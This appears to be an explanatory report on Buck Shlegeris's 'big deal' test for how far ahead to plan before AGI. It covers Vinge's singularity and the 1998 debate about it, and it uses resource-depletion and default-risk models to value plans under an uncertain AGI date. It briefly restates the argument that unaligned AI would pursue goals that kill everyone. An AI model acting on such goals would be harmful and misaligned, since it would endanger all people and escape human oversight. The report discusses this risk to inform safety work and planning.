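# "Big deal" thresholds: events so transformative that plans should not reach past them

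## What "big deal" means and where the test comes from

In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, Buck Shlegeris (2020) used "big deal" to mean an event after which plans made today should not include any specific, concrete steps. People can plan up to the event and work on the event itself, but a detailed plan that runs past it is probably wasted effort. Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, used this threshold to decide what to work on. He thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a system that can do all the kinds of intellectual work humans do, would be a big deal and might well be the next one.

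He presented this to the effective altruism club at Stanford University on 19 January 2020. (Effective altruists try to work out where their time and money will do the most good.) That February he posted a heavily edited transcript on the movement's online forum. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Forum Prize winners for February 2020* lists it in first place. A "crux", in the title, is a claim that would lead a person to change their view if it turned out to be false.

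When an audience member asked for a definition, Shlegeris answered that it is basically dumb to make "plans that have phases which are concrete, and happen after the AGI". Later, while asking the room to name other events that could change the world, he told people not to make "specific concrete plans which have steps that happen after that thing happens". The second wording is more useful because it applies to any event and adds the word "specific". The addition looks deliberate, since in his next sentence he began to say that people should have no plans past a certain event, then corrected himself to no specific plans.

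He explained the first wording with an analogy. If he knew that aliens would mount a major invasion in a year, almost all of his plans would be stupid, and all of his five-year plans would be bad. One such plan might be to spend two years on a degree, one year finding a job and two years saving for a house. Most of those steps would come after the invasion, and they depend on universities, employers and banks still working roughly as they do now, so the invasion could ruin the plan even if the planner survived. The analogy is simpler than the real case because the planner knows that the invasion is coming and when, while nobody has a known date for AGI.

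### What the wording covers

The test covers specific plans and leaves people free to think about the future in other ways. In the comments under *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, one reader objected that a person can assume a big deal and still make informed guesses, and even plans, about the world after it. The reader cited *The Age of Em*, in which the economist Robin Hanson assumes that copies of human brains run on computers and uses existing sciences to work out what their society would be like. The reader suggested that the only drawback of looking past a big deal might be increasing uncertainty.

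This objection to the definition mostly fails, because Hanson wrote a forecast, which has no steps for anyone to carry out. But the reader is right that uncertainty comes in degrees, and Shlegeris gave no rule for when a guess about the future becomes a specific plan. Many real plans fall somewhere between "Keep some money in reserve", which surely passes the test, and "Move to Denver in 2034 and work as a tax accountant", which surely fails it. Another commenter took the claim to be that future plans would be "suspect", which is weaker than "dumb" and easier to defend.

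The test applies to when a plan's steps happen, and the benefits can come at any time. The whole argument depends on this distinction. Ruling out every plan whose benefits come after the event would have ruled out Shlegeris's own job, since someone who does safety research now hopes for a benefit that arrives after AGI, possibly long after. But the steps, which are doing the research and persuading the people building AGI to use it, all come before AGI.

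A big deal can be good or bad, although the mention of aliens makes it sound like a disaster. Shlegeris said that a computer able to do smart things would make a difference that "could be really good, or really bad". An AI that cured every disease and gave everyone an income for life would upset a retirement plan about as much as an alien invasion would. Calling an event a big deal therefore leaves open whether anyone should try to hurry it or stop it.

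Finally, whether an event is a big deal depends on the world in which it happens. Shlegeris claimed that AGI would be a big deal if it was cheap enough to run and "if it showed up here". He said "here" to set aside worlds very different from this one, though it included the world as he expected it to look in ten years. His example of a different world was one that already has whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. He thought this was almost surely feasible, and said AGI would be a much smaller deal in a world that already had it. Presumably the upheaval would already have happened there, and people would already have thrown out their old plans. Nobody can therefore draw up a fixed list of big deals, since whether an event belongs on it depends on what has come first.

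One commenter asked, in effect, why emulation should be treated as a rival to AGI rather than as one way of getting it, since both would produce a machine that can do what people do. Another, guessing at Shlegeris's reasons, replied that different kinds of preparation would help with each. People trying to make emulations safe could draw on human values, introspection and the psychology literature, but an AGI might share nothing with its makers that would let them do the same. This guess fits what Shlegeris was using the test for.

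### What the test was for

At about fifteen, Shlegeris came across a simple argument for AI safety work. Powerful AI systems would make the world very different. Nobody knows how to align them, meaning make them pursue what people want. Almost any goals they could have would lead them to kill everyone. So some people should research how to align them.

By 2020 he thought this argument left many questions open, including which events would come first. If AI is 500 years away and whole-brain emulation or nanotechnology is 20 years away, then people should obviously not be working on AI safety now. Every sentence of the simple argument could be true in that world and its conclusion would still be wrong. He said the same would apply if some other threat to human survival might strike within 20 years and AI was certain not to arrive for 100. These numbers were hypothetical. When asked, he said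 he did not expect emulation within 20 years, but that he would make AI safety a lower priority if he thought emulation would come before AI.

The test shows why it matters whether emulation or AGI arrives first, although Shlegeris did not spell out every step of the argument. Safety research only helps if somebody uses it when they build AGI. If emulation arrives first and is a big deal, people would be using the research after it, in a world that nobody today can describe in any detail, so a plan that relies on the research fails the test. If AGI arrives first, no step of the plan comes after a big deal, so it passes.

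So he needed two claims. The first is that AGI would be a big deal if it showed up here. The second is that AGI is "plausibly soonish", by which he meant less than 50 years off, and is the next big deal. He needed both because the research would be aimed past a threshold if another big deal came before AGI. And if AGI came next but left the world much as it is, people could plan past it and would have no special reason to focus on it.

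The 50-year figure comes from a separate worry, that distance in time alone can make a plan fail, even if no big deal happens along the way. Shlegeris said that even if the world in 100 years were going to look like this one with "mildly better iPhones", trying to affect it today would be really hard, and trying to affect a single event 50 years away would be harder still. He would have reconsidered his life plans if he had learned that AGI could not arrive within 50 years.

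When he asked the room for rivals to AGI, the first two answers were very widespread genetic engineering and nuclear war. Genetic engineering here means choosing or editing the genes of future children, widely and with strong effects. He agreed at once that it would be a big deal if it were powerful enough. He was more tentative about war and other catastrophes. He thought anything that might kill a billion people was plausibly important enough to work on instead of AGI, but he didn't consider this "a total slam dunk".

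Someone could accept both claims and still spend the years before AGI on something other than AI safety that pays off quickly, like distributing malaria nets. The test would allow that. To justify his work on AI safety, Shlegeris added three more claims: that thinking ahead about AGI can do good, that AGI's builders would use good solutions if they had them, and that his own research was the right kind. One commenter also pointed out that the argument bears on whether AI safety is the most important thing a given person could do, not on whether anybody should do it at all.

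In 2023 Shlegeris planned his own life along similar lines, without using the phrase. In *A freshman year during the AI midgame* he decided to act as if he had four years before progress towards AGI should substantially change how he spent his time, and then three more before AI had transformed the world "unrecognizably". The essay gives ideas for both periods but no plan for the years after them. He had in mind exploratory research and learning for the first period, then more practical work, probably closer to the AI companies, for the second.

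### Large changes and ruined plans

In a note that he added after the Stanford talk, Shlegeris pointed readers to a "related definition" by Holden Karnofsky, who was then choosing causes for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed version, which an AI can meet in any of three ways:

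- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could do the tasks behind most of the full-time jobs of 2016, or behind more than half of world wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It could be a technology in its own right, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

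The term is broader than both AGI and superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. A system that could only read scientific papers, form hypotheses and design experiments might speed up science enough to count as transformative, even if it lacked many ordinary human abilities. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) attributes the term's spread among scholars to this same possibility that AI could transform society without human-level abilities.

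Karnofsky was deciding where to give money, so he judged the size of a development by how many people it would affect and how deeply. Shlegeris's test is whether a plan would still work after the development. The two tests can give different results.

The industrial revolution is the obvious case of a huge change that left many plans intact. It is also the yardstick in Karnofsky's definition, and a demanding one. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complained that most people who encounter the definition imagine something far too small. He wrote that the transition that followed the industrial revolution was a much larger change in human well-being than the Black Death or the two world wars. One data series behind that judgement, from his *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, shows world output per person staying between about $90 and $200 (at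 1990 prices) from ancient times to 1800, then reaching $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000.

People living through the start of the Industrial Revolution would have noticed much less. The economist N. F. R. Crafts's estimates, which appear on the reference site Econlib, show British income per person rising from about $400 in 1760 to $430 in 1800, in 1970 dollars, or less than 1 percent every five years. Some people were affected far more than this average suggests, and a hand weaver whose trade was moving into the mills had reason to abandon his plans. But a Briton in 1760 with an ordinary five-year plan, such as finishing an apprenticeship and opening a shop, could mostly have kept to it.

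Read literally, the definition also covers events that ruin one person's plans while the world goes on as before. If a doctor tells a patient that she has a year to live, her five-year plans become as bad as Shlegeris's would be if the aliens were on their way, so the diagnosis counts as a big deal for her. Shlegeris evidently had in mind events that ruin nearly everyone's plans at once, although neither of his wordings includes that condition.

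Defining a big deal by its size leaves out how fast the change happens relative to the length of a plan. Ajeya Cotra, interviewed in Wilbin (2026), *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, thinks there is a pretty good chance that by 2050 the world will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of the hunter-gatherers. The last change of that size took about 10,000 years and didn't disrupt most people's plans. If it took 24 years, it would be complete before a 30-year mortgage was paid off. Karnofsky's later explanation of "transformative" is closer to Shlegeris's concern. In Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, the word means bringing people into "a new, qualitatively unfamiliar future".

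A slow enough AI transition could therefore satisfy Karnofsky's 2016 definition without being a big deal in Shlegeris's sense. *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (Cowen, 2026) raises a related difficulty. Cowen, an economist, accepts that AI is becoming very powerful but doubts that AGI is well defined, and he expects "a continuum rather than a discrete point". Shlegeris's test needs an event with a before and an after. If Cowen is right, a planner has no particular day at which to stop listing steps, and can only make the plan vaguer the further ahead it goes.

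## Why a plan might fail after a great change

Shlegeris's alien invasion would ruin a five-year plan in several ways at once. He had no reason to separate them, but the differences matter to planners, who can often do something about steps planned for after the event if they know how those steps would fail. The five categories below are this report's own.

### Five ways for a later step to fail

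Sometimes nobody can foresee what a step in a plan would do. A city council might plan to retrain its bus drivers as bookkeepers once AGI arrives. The council may still exist and have the money then, but nobody today can tell whether the retraining would help the drivers or waste two years of their lives. The best response is to set money aside for the drivers now and decide later how to spend it.

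In other cases, the people or institutions the step depends on are gone. A grandmother might leave money to one university to pay for her grandson's degree in 2045, but the university might have closed by then. Putting off the choice wouldn't help her, because she may not be alive to make it. She needs a trustee with the power to pick another school.

A step can also fail because the assets behind it have lost their value. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted in 1998 that new technologies would be so superior, and so easy to install, that people would adopt them even where they had huge investments in the old ones. He added that owners of the old infrastructure might see this as an enormous disaster. If a pension fund plans to sell a telephone network after such a change, it should sell sooner or spread its money across assets whose prices would not all fall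 together.

The goal itself may also stop mattering. In *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995), Vinge said his dream was to be a whole lot smarter and live forever, but he saw problems with it. He said a mind of ordinary human capacity that lived for 10,000 years would be like a tape loop, and a mind that grew enough to avoid this might no longer be the same person. Someone who saves all her life for a very long lifespan might therefore find, once she can buy it, that she doesn't want it. She would have to ask what she wanted the extra years for and plan around that, because neither a trustee nor a spread of investments would help.

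The last kind of failure is mostly good news: a step in the plan becomes unnecessary because there is a better way to reach the goal. For example, a chemist might plan to spend thirty years testing compounds against a rare disease, but AGI might arrive in year ten and find a drug in a week. She would have the drug she wanted and lose only the effort she had spent on unnecessary testing. She should therefore start with work that nobody could do later, such as collecting tissue from patients who are alive now, and leave the testing until last.

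One event can cause several of these failures, and the aliens would probably cause at least three. But four of the five are predictions about the world after the event, such as that the university will close or that the telephone network will be worthless. Each prediction needs its own argument, and people may be right about universities and wrong about telephones. The fifth, unforeseeability, would count against every later step at once. If it holds, it is the strongest ground for Shlegeris's test, and people had been arguing about it since the 1990s.

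### The wall and the goldfish

The best-known statement of the idea is Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

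Vinge's argument was mainly about speed. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection works. People solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try things out in their heads first. Machines that ran the same kind of trial at much higher speeds would be as far ahead of people as people are of animals, and their progress would include building still more intelligent machines. Vinge had "only analogies to point to", chiefly the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or two after that.

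Vinge's phrase "an opaque wall across the future" comes from a passage about his fellow novelists. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to tell specific stories about what technology may do. They could once set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but Vinge thought they were now finding that their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable quite soon. His original complaint was about specific stories, which is close to Shlegeris's complaint about specific plans. A novelist who can't say what people will do for a living in 2060 has much the same problem as a teenager choosing a career for 2060.

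Elsewhere Vinge made the claim much stronger. He told Kelly that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", and in a later interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke he called the world after the change "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it. He liked to support this with comparisons to animals. In a 2008 interview that appears in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. For Reason magazine, his example was a flatworm at the opera.

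Speed and strangeness are separate reasons why people might not know what will happen after the singularity. If change is merely fast, people could still understand the events, and a plan would fail because it was out of date. Someone could fix it by waiting for news. If the events were too strange for people to understand, news wouldn't help.

Vinge also wrote in the 1993 paper that "we are the initiators". He thought people were free to set the initial conditions so that things happened in less harmful ways, though the right nudge might not be clear, as when starting an avalanche. This is hard to reconcile with a completely unknowable world, because someone who knew nothing about where the avalanche would go would have no reason to choose one nudge over another.

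### Other things people mean by "singularity"

People have also used "the singularity" to mean things other than Vinge's claim about knowledge, and these have different consequences for a planner. Yudkowsky (2007), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, sorted believers into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
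| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
| Event Horizon | Minds better than human ones will make the future weirder than most science fiction | Nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do without being at least as smart, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable |
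| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still, in a loop | The loop runs away at the speed of transistors and produces superintelligence before it hits physical limits |

Yudkowsky put Vinge in the Event Horizon school. He pointed out that the different schools' core claims support each other, but their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, if someone predicts what 2099 will be like by extending today's computer hardware curves past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, they are claiming to foresee what the Event Horizon school says nobody can.

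The example given for the strong Event Horizon claim is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. A person would have to play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move, but a spectator who couldn't predict a single move could still have bet sensibly on the winner. Someone can be ignorant of the details and well informed about the result, so the example doesn't establish that the future is "absolutely unpredictable".

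Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) lists nine meanings of the term. Only one is a "prediction horizon", a point past which rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from what people know now. Most of the others concern growth or reorganisation. They include a crisis caused by too much complexity, a shift to a new form of organisation, such as humanity giving way to its successors, and progress that becomes infinite in a finite time, which Sandberg said few if any people find plausible.

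At least one meaning on the list would make the far future easier to plan for. Some writers use "singularity" for the moment when technological progress begins to slow down. Sandberg modelled this with the equation X′ = r(K − X)X, where X is the amount of knowledge, K is the most that anyone could ever know and r sets the rate of growth. Growth is fastest when X reaches half of K, then falls towards zero. If this model were right, change would slow after the period of fastest growth, and a step planned for the distant future could be safer than one planned for next year.

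He also described a case where the singularity would be a surprise even if progress did not accelerate. Suppose that machine intelligence grows at a constant rate while human intelligence stays the same, and that people are bad at noticing differences between minds much duller than their own. Machines would seem to make no progress for years and then suddenly overtake people. Those who failed to see this coming might understand it perfectly well afterwards. A prediction horizon is an event that nobody can see past, so an event does not qualify merely because it was unexpected.

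### The 1998 discussion

The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), he invited 34 people to comment specifically on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. An open discussion followed from 6 to 20 September on the Extropians email list, whose members were enthusiasts for radical technology.

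Nick Bostrom split the concept into three claims: that change becomes extremely fast (Verticality), that superintelligence appears (Superintelligence), and that nobody can predict what comes afterwards (Unpredictability). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom was not at all sure that the third would hold even if the first two did. He regretted that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition, because he thought this stopped them from thinking.

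His main objection was practical. He took unpredictability to mean that people don't know much about the world after the singularity and can't find out. Anyone who really believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they would have no idea how their actions now would affect the result. The objection shows that people who work on making the singularity go well, as Vinge hoped they would, can't also believe that it is completely unpredictable, but it doesn't prove that the future is predictable.

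Bostrom then predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were many competing agents, he thought we could use economics to predict some of what they did. He also thought we could predict a great deal from the values of the people who built the superintelligence, because it would have the power to make the world fit those values. On this view, the future has a fairly small number of possible tracks, one for each set of values the builders might plausibly have, and once events are on a track they follow it to the end.

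The weak point is the assumption that the machine will share its builders' values. Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake could produce a superintelligence with values nobody intended, but he treated this as the exception. In the simple argument that brought Shlegeris to AI safety, it is the likely result. Yet that argument, like Bostrom's, makes a prediction about the world after AGI, in this case a confident one that everyone will be dead.

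None of these predictions would be much use to someone with an ordinary plan. Knowing that a wave of settlement will head for the stars, for example, doesn't help anyone decide whether to buy a house in Ohio. Bostrom conceded part of this, saying that even if people knew the future would contain as much pleasure as possible, they might be unable to work out what arrangement of matter would achieve that, or to imagine what living there would be like.

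Hanson disputed the analogy that people trying to understand much more capable minds are like goldfish trying to understand people. He argued that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of abstract thought, and that their being somewhat less intelligent than people matters little. In his view, language and general reasoning were a sharp break in evolution that separates humans from other animals. A creature that can think abstractly and knows a lot about minds should be able to grasp the general nature of much more capable ones, at least if somebody explains them. Groups can also understand things that are too complex for one person, as they already do with some machines.

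Hanson also doubted that minds would improve so quickly, because making a mind cleverer gets harder once the easy improvements are used up, and average intelligence test scores had risen for a century without accelerating. He saw the future as a "fog of possibilities" that thickens with distance, as it always has, with no sharp horizon. He accepted that new kinds of mind might thicken the fog somewhat more.

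Hanson argues well against the goldfish comparison, but he shows only that people could understand a superhuman mind that already existed and was willing to explain itself. A planner has to predict what such a mind will do before anyone has built one. A bright student in 1700 could have learned modern chemistry from a patient teacher, but could not have predicted the price of fertiliser in 1950.

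The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the thirteen, made a similar distinction between understanding and prediction. He counted an event as predictable as long as its possible outcomes are not all equally likely, and by that standard people can predict something about almost any future. For example, the laws of physics would very probably prevent even a machine that dominated the Earth from sending signals faster than light. But he was unsure whether anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, which most plans depend on and which are already hard to forecast.

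The philosopher Max More accepted that superintelligence would come but doubted that it would change everything within weeks, because it would need money, cooperation and physical equipment from people and organisations that move slowly. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity appeared to improve. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with the old rules lasting for years.

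If More is right, some later steps in a plan would still work for a while, because the banks and courts they rely on would still be there. His argument is stronger for a world with one or a few superintelligences than for a world with a great many. Sandberg concluded from his review of growth models that extremely rapid growth would become likely if people could copy mental capital, as they could with AI. Copies could also staff the slow organisations that More expected to hold back change. Physical work, like building a power station, would still take time.

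### Vinge's replies

Vinge softened his claim that superhumans would be unknowable after noticing that commentators criticized it most often. He argued instead that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this a mild form of the claim and thought it was still very credible.

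He replied to Hanson's argument about general cognition by saying that he did "not have any killer argument". His intuition still favoured the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a view like Hanson's more and more plausible. He could imagine a superhuman whose conscious mind was no deeper than a person's, but whose intuition was extraordinarily good because it drew on a vast amount of unconscious processing. Such a creature would be fairly easy to picture, since people already depend on mental processes they aren't aware of.

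Hanson had asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who told others not to think past the singularity, and Vinge didn't quite do that. He said that he liked to speculate about superhumans because it was fun, and that such speculation was "a matter of life and death" if the change came gradually, in a "soft take-off". He hoped for a slow transition because it would be much safer, but he expected a very fast one.

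Ten days into the open discussion, Vinge clarified the limits of his claim. In *Singularity: Vinge responds* (Vinge, 1998), a message that Hanson forwarded to the list, he wrote that his two points left the form of the post-human world "not at all specified or restricted". For planning, he used three scenarios: no singularity, a fast one and a slow one. He then ranked some possibilities. A very fast takeoff came first, followed by no singularity at all because people would never learn to manage such complicated software. These are forecasts of whether and how the change would arrive, so he could make them without claiming to know what came after it. Frustrated, Hanson concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans, and gave up trying to keep the discussion on one concept.

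Some people on the list preferred the word "horizon", since a horizon moves back as the traveller moves forward. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge on "horizon" v "singularity"*, agreed that the word was better for a person who became greater than human along the way, but he kept "singularity" for two reasons. "Horizon" sounded to him like past technological changes, which the flexible human mind had been able to absorb, and he expected this one to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. "Horizon" also implies that the same traveller arrives. Vinge compared the change to a fertilised egg growing into a child. One could say the egg has merely been enhanced, but it would be odd to say it has travelled to a new place.

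The roboticist Hans Moravec raised the traveller's point with Vinge in 1982. As Vinge recalled it for Orban, Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because he intended "to ride that curve" and expected to understand what was happening the whole way. This may be a good reason not to worry about being left behind, but it doesn't justify fixing a plan today. The later, cleverer Moravec will be the one who understands what is happening, and he can make his own plans then.

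Vinge moved only part of the way towards Hanson's view. In the same 2008 interview, he said he was probably more strongly on the side of the event horizon than most people. He also said that what humanity did would matter if the transition took years, but he was still wary of planning because nobody could see the causes and effects that make one thing dangerous and another harmless.

### What ignorance does to plans

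Suppose first that the strong claim is true and people can know nothing about the world after AGI. This would defeat every later step, as Shlegeris's test requires, but it would also defeat his job, since the benefit he hopes for comes after AGI. A project like this is worth its cost, c, only if

(p₁ − p₀) × V > c

where p₁ is the chance of a good outcome with the project, p₀ is the chance without it, and V is how much better a good outcome is than a bad one. Someone who knows nothing about the world afterwards has no reason to think that p₁ is higher than p₀, and can't even say which outcomes are good. AI safety research would come out no better than a long holiday. This is Bostrom's objection with the quantities written in, and it means that nobody can use total ignorance to argue for working on AGI.

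A person needs very little knowledge to escape this result. Someone who believes only that a future with people in it is probably better than one without them, and that some piece of research makes a future with people more likely, has a reason to do the research. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell described "singular points", such as a rock balanced on a mountainside, where an imperceptible push decides which of two valleys it falls into. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* recounts that he thought prediction became impossible at such points, and takes this as a reason to act before events pass out of human control. That follows only if someone knows which outcome is better and which actions would make it more likely.

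Partial ignorance does more damage to detailed plans than to simple ones. Suppose a plan depends on ten guesses about the future, each with a 90 percent chance of being right. If the guesses are independent, the whole plan has about a 35 percent chance of working. If AGI cuts the chance of each guess being right to 60 percent, the plan's chance drops to about 0.6 percent. A general aim that depends on only one such guess, like having some money in reserve, still has a 60 percent chance. Real guesses are rarely independent, so the true numbers would be less extreme, but even moderate uncertainty can ruin a detailed plan, such as one for a career in a particular city.

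This fits Shlegeris's second wording, which rules out "specific concrete plans", much better than his first, but it leaves open whether there is a threshold at all. In *Re: The Singularity*, a July message to the Extropians list, Hanson (1998) argued that predicting a later time from an earlier one always gets harder as the gap between them grows, and that someone who believes in a horizon must also claim that a special date within the gap adds further difficulty. Without such a date, "make no detailed plans past AGI" would be the familiar advice not to plan in detail very far ahead.

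In a message a few days earlier, Hanson had asked whether his forecasts of 2098 were really no more accurate than an ancestor's would have been in 1898. If the singularity came before 2098 and blocked all knowledge of what followed, they would be no more accurate, despite an extra century of physics, biology and computing. Few people would accept that. This is a reason to reject a complete block, but not Vinge's mild claim that progress after superhuman intelligence would be less understandable in kind. His claim would still make forecasting past Hanson's special date more difficult, and a little extra difficulty might be enough to make a detailed plan fail.

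How soon the difficulty arrives matters as much as how large it is. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) observed that Vinge expected changes within a few years of superhuman AI that most people would accept as possible over a billion years. Almost anyone would agree that the world in a billion years is beyond their understanding, but people don't change their retirement plans because of it.

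## How an uncertain arrival date changes a plan's value

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so a planner can't keep the steps that come before it and delete the rest. In the 1970s, economists studied a similar problem, asking how fast people should use up a resource such as oil if somebody might invent a replacement, such as nuclear fusion, at an unknown date. Dasgupta and Heal (1974) studied the case where the invention makes the remaining stock worthless. *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1981) covers the more general case where the stock can keep part of its value.

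### The price of something that may become obsolete

The result depends on three quantities. The interest rate is r. The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per year that the invention arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. The surviving share, s, is the fraction of the oil's price that remains just after the invention.

Suppose a barrel of oil sells for p today, and its owner thinks about keeping it for a short time, θ. With probability λθ the invention arrives and the barrel is worth sp. Otherwise its price rises by some amount, Δp. The owner could also sell the barrel now and lend out the money, which would grow to (1 + rθ)p. If owners care only about average returns, they will be willing both to hold oil and to lend only when the two pay the same:

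λθ × sp + (1 − λθ)(p + Δp) = (1 + rθ)p

Subtracting p from both sides, dividing by pθ and letting θ shrink towards zero gives

growth rate of the price = r + λ(1 − s)

The term λ(1 − s) is the owner's expected loss per year from the invention. Until the invention arrives, the price has to rise fast enough to make up for that loss. If the invention would leave the price alone (s = 1), the price grows at the ordinary interest rate. If it would make the oil worthless (s = 0), the owner acts as if the interest rate were r + λ.

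Lenders face the same problem with a bond whose issuer might default. *Defaultable Term Structure Models with Fractional Recovery of Par* (Duffie, 1998) describes an earlier model by Duffie and Ken Singleton. In that model, lenders use the same formula as in the oil case, discounting the promised payments at the riskless interest rate plus the expected rate of loss from default.

Expecting an invention can change what people do long before it arrives. Dasgupta and Stiglitz suggested that sixteenth-century England may have lost its forests because people had better ways of mining coal, or expected them soon, so it made sense to stop replanting and use up the trees. The usual explanation is that the loss of forests came first, making timber expensive and leading people to find better ways of mining coal. Dasgupta and Stiglitz offered their account as a possible reading of the history and did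 not test it.

### From oil to plans

The application to plans is this report's own. Suppose the last step of a plan happens in T years and brings a payoff worth 100 at that time. If AGI might arrive first and leave the plan with only a share s of its value, the plan is worth

100 × e^(−[r + λ(1 − s)]T)

today. The table uses an interest rate of 3 percent and a hazard rate of 7 percent. These are round numbers for illustration and do not come from a forecast.

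| Payoff of 100 due in | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 61 | 72 | 86 |
| 10 years | 37 | 52 | 74 |
| 30 years | 5 | 14 | 41 |

When s is 0, the plan has value only if it finishes before AGI arrives. Interest alone would reduce the ten-year payoff to 74, and the chance of about 50 percent that AGI has not arrived by then halves this to 37. The chance that AGI has not arrived within thirty years is about 12 percent, so the thirty-year plan keeps only about an eighth of the value it would have without AGI.

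Shlegeris's test is the case s = 0, since he thought steps after a big deal were wasted. Even then, if the date is unknown, plans lose value gradually as they get longer, and there is no year at which their value suddenly drops to zero. A thirty-year plan that takes almost no resources could still be worth starting, even though a five-year plan that takes a lot of them might not be.

A plan's value also depends on when the planner has to pay. Take a plan that costs 45 and returns 100 in ten years, with s = 0. If the cost is due today, the plan loses about 8. If it is due in year nine, there is a 47 percent chance that AGI will arrive first and the planner will never have to pay. The cost is then worth only about 18 today, and the plan gains about 18. Uncertainty about AGI's date therefore most reduces the value of plans that require years of effort before they return anything.

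Some assets might be worth more after the event. If s is 1.5, the formula gives 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 percent, so an owner would be willing to hold the asset even if its price fell by half a percent a year before the event, because the event might raise its price. Economists disagree about whether capital in general would gain or lose value from AGI.

The middle column of the table depends on what "half" means. In the oil formula, s is a share of the price just before the event, and that price is already low because buyers fear the event. Duffie contrasts this with a different convention, in which the holder of a failed bond keeps a share of what a safe bond would be worth. That often suits plans better. A half-ruined plan might simply pay 50 on the due date, where it would have paid 100. Its value today is then

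100 × e^(−rT) × [e^(−λT) + s(1 − e^(−λT))]

which comes to 55 for the ten-year plan and 23 for the thirty-year one. The thirty-year figure is much higher than the table's 14. However likely AGI becomes, it can't fall below 20, which is half of what the plan would be worth if AGI were never coming. So anyone who thinks that AGI would spoil their plans only in part has much less reason to give up the long ones.

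### Why no single date will do

Treating the median forecast for AGI as a fixed date ignores the chance that AGI arrives earlier or later. With a hazard rate of 7 percent a year, the median is 9.9 years away, so a planner using this shortcut would make ordinary plans for 9.9 years and none after that.

But a ten-year plan has about an even chance of finishing before AGI arrives. Under the shortcut, a payoff of 100 due in nine years is worth 76 today, and one due in eleven years is worth nothing. With s = 0, their true values are 41 and 33. The shortcut almost doubles the value of the first payoff and ignores the second, which is worth only 8 less.

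No single cutoff date gives the right value for every plan. An income of 1 a year that starts now and stops when AGI arrives is worth 10 today, the same as an income that is certain to last 11.9 years. If the income starts in ten years instead, the cutoff that gives the right value is 15.4 years from now. To find the right cutoff for a plan, a planner must first calculate the plan's value with the uncertain arrival date, which is the calculation the cutoff was supposed to replace.

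Dasgupta and Stiglitz proved a stronger result for their oil economy. If people knew when the invention would arrive, they would plan to run out of oil on that day if the stock was small, or on a later date if it was large. If they don't know, they should always keep some oil in the ground until the invention arrives. No known date leads to that behaviour, so none can stand in for the uncertain one. They warned that the error from using a single date, such as the mean, "could indeed be great".

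The proof assumes that people would pay almost any price for the last barrels. Similarly, a research team needs enough money to keep a few people on staff to be of any use. If the team has a fixed grant and treats the median date for AGI, year ten, as certain, it will spend its last dollar that year. About half the time, the team will run out of money before AGI arrives.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that uncertainty about when an invention will arrive can be a reason either to save oil or to use it faster, depending on how much there is. With a large stock of cheap oil, an early invention makes no difference, because people will go on burning the oil anyway, while a late one leaves them short. People should therefore save more than they would if the invention were sure to arrive on its average date. With a small stock, saving is itself a sacrifice, and uncertainty can be a reason to use the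 oil faster, provided that demand still responds enough to price when prices are high. The result surprised Dasgupta and Stiglitz, and they advised caution about it, partly because it was not obvious that the average date was the right comparison.

There is an equivalent interest rate, even though there is no equivalent date. People who ignored the invention but discounted the future at r + λ(1 − s) would use the oil at the right speed. In the oil model, this rate rises over time. As the stock shrinks, the price of oil climbs, but its price after the invention can never exceed the cost of the substitute, so s falls towards zero and the discount rate approaches r + λ. Adding the hazard rate to the interest rate is correct only when s is close to zero.

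### When today's decision doesn't depend on later years

The formula gives the value of a later payoff. Sometimes a planner doesn't need to know this value, because today's best decision is the same whatever happens later.

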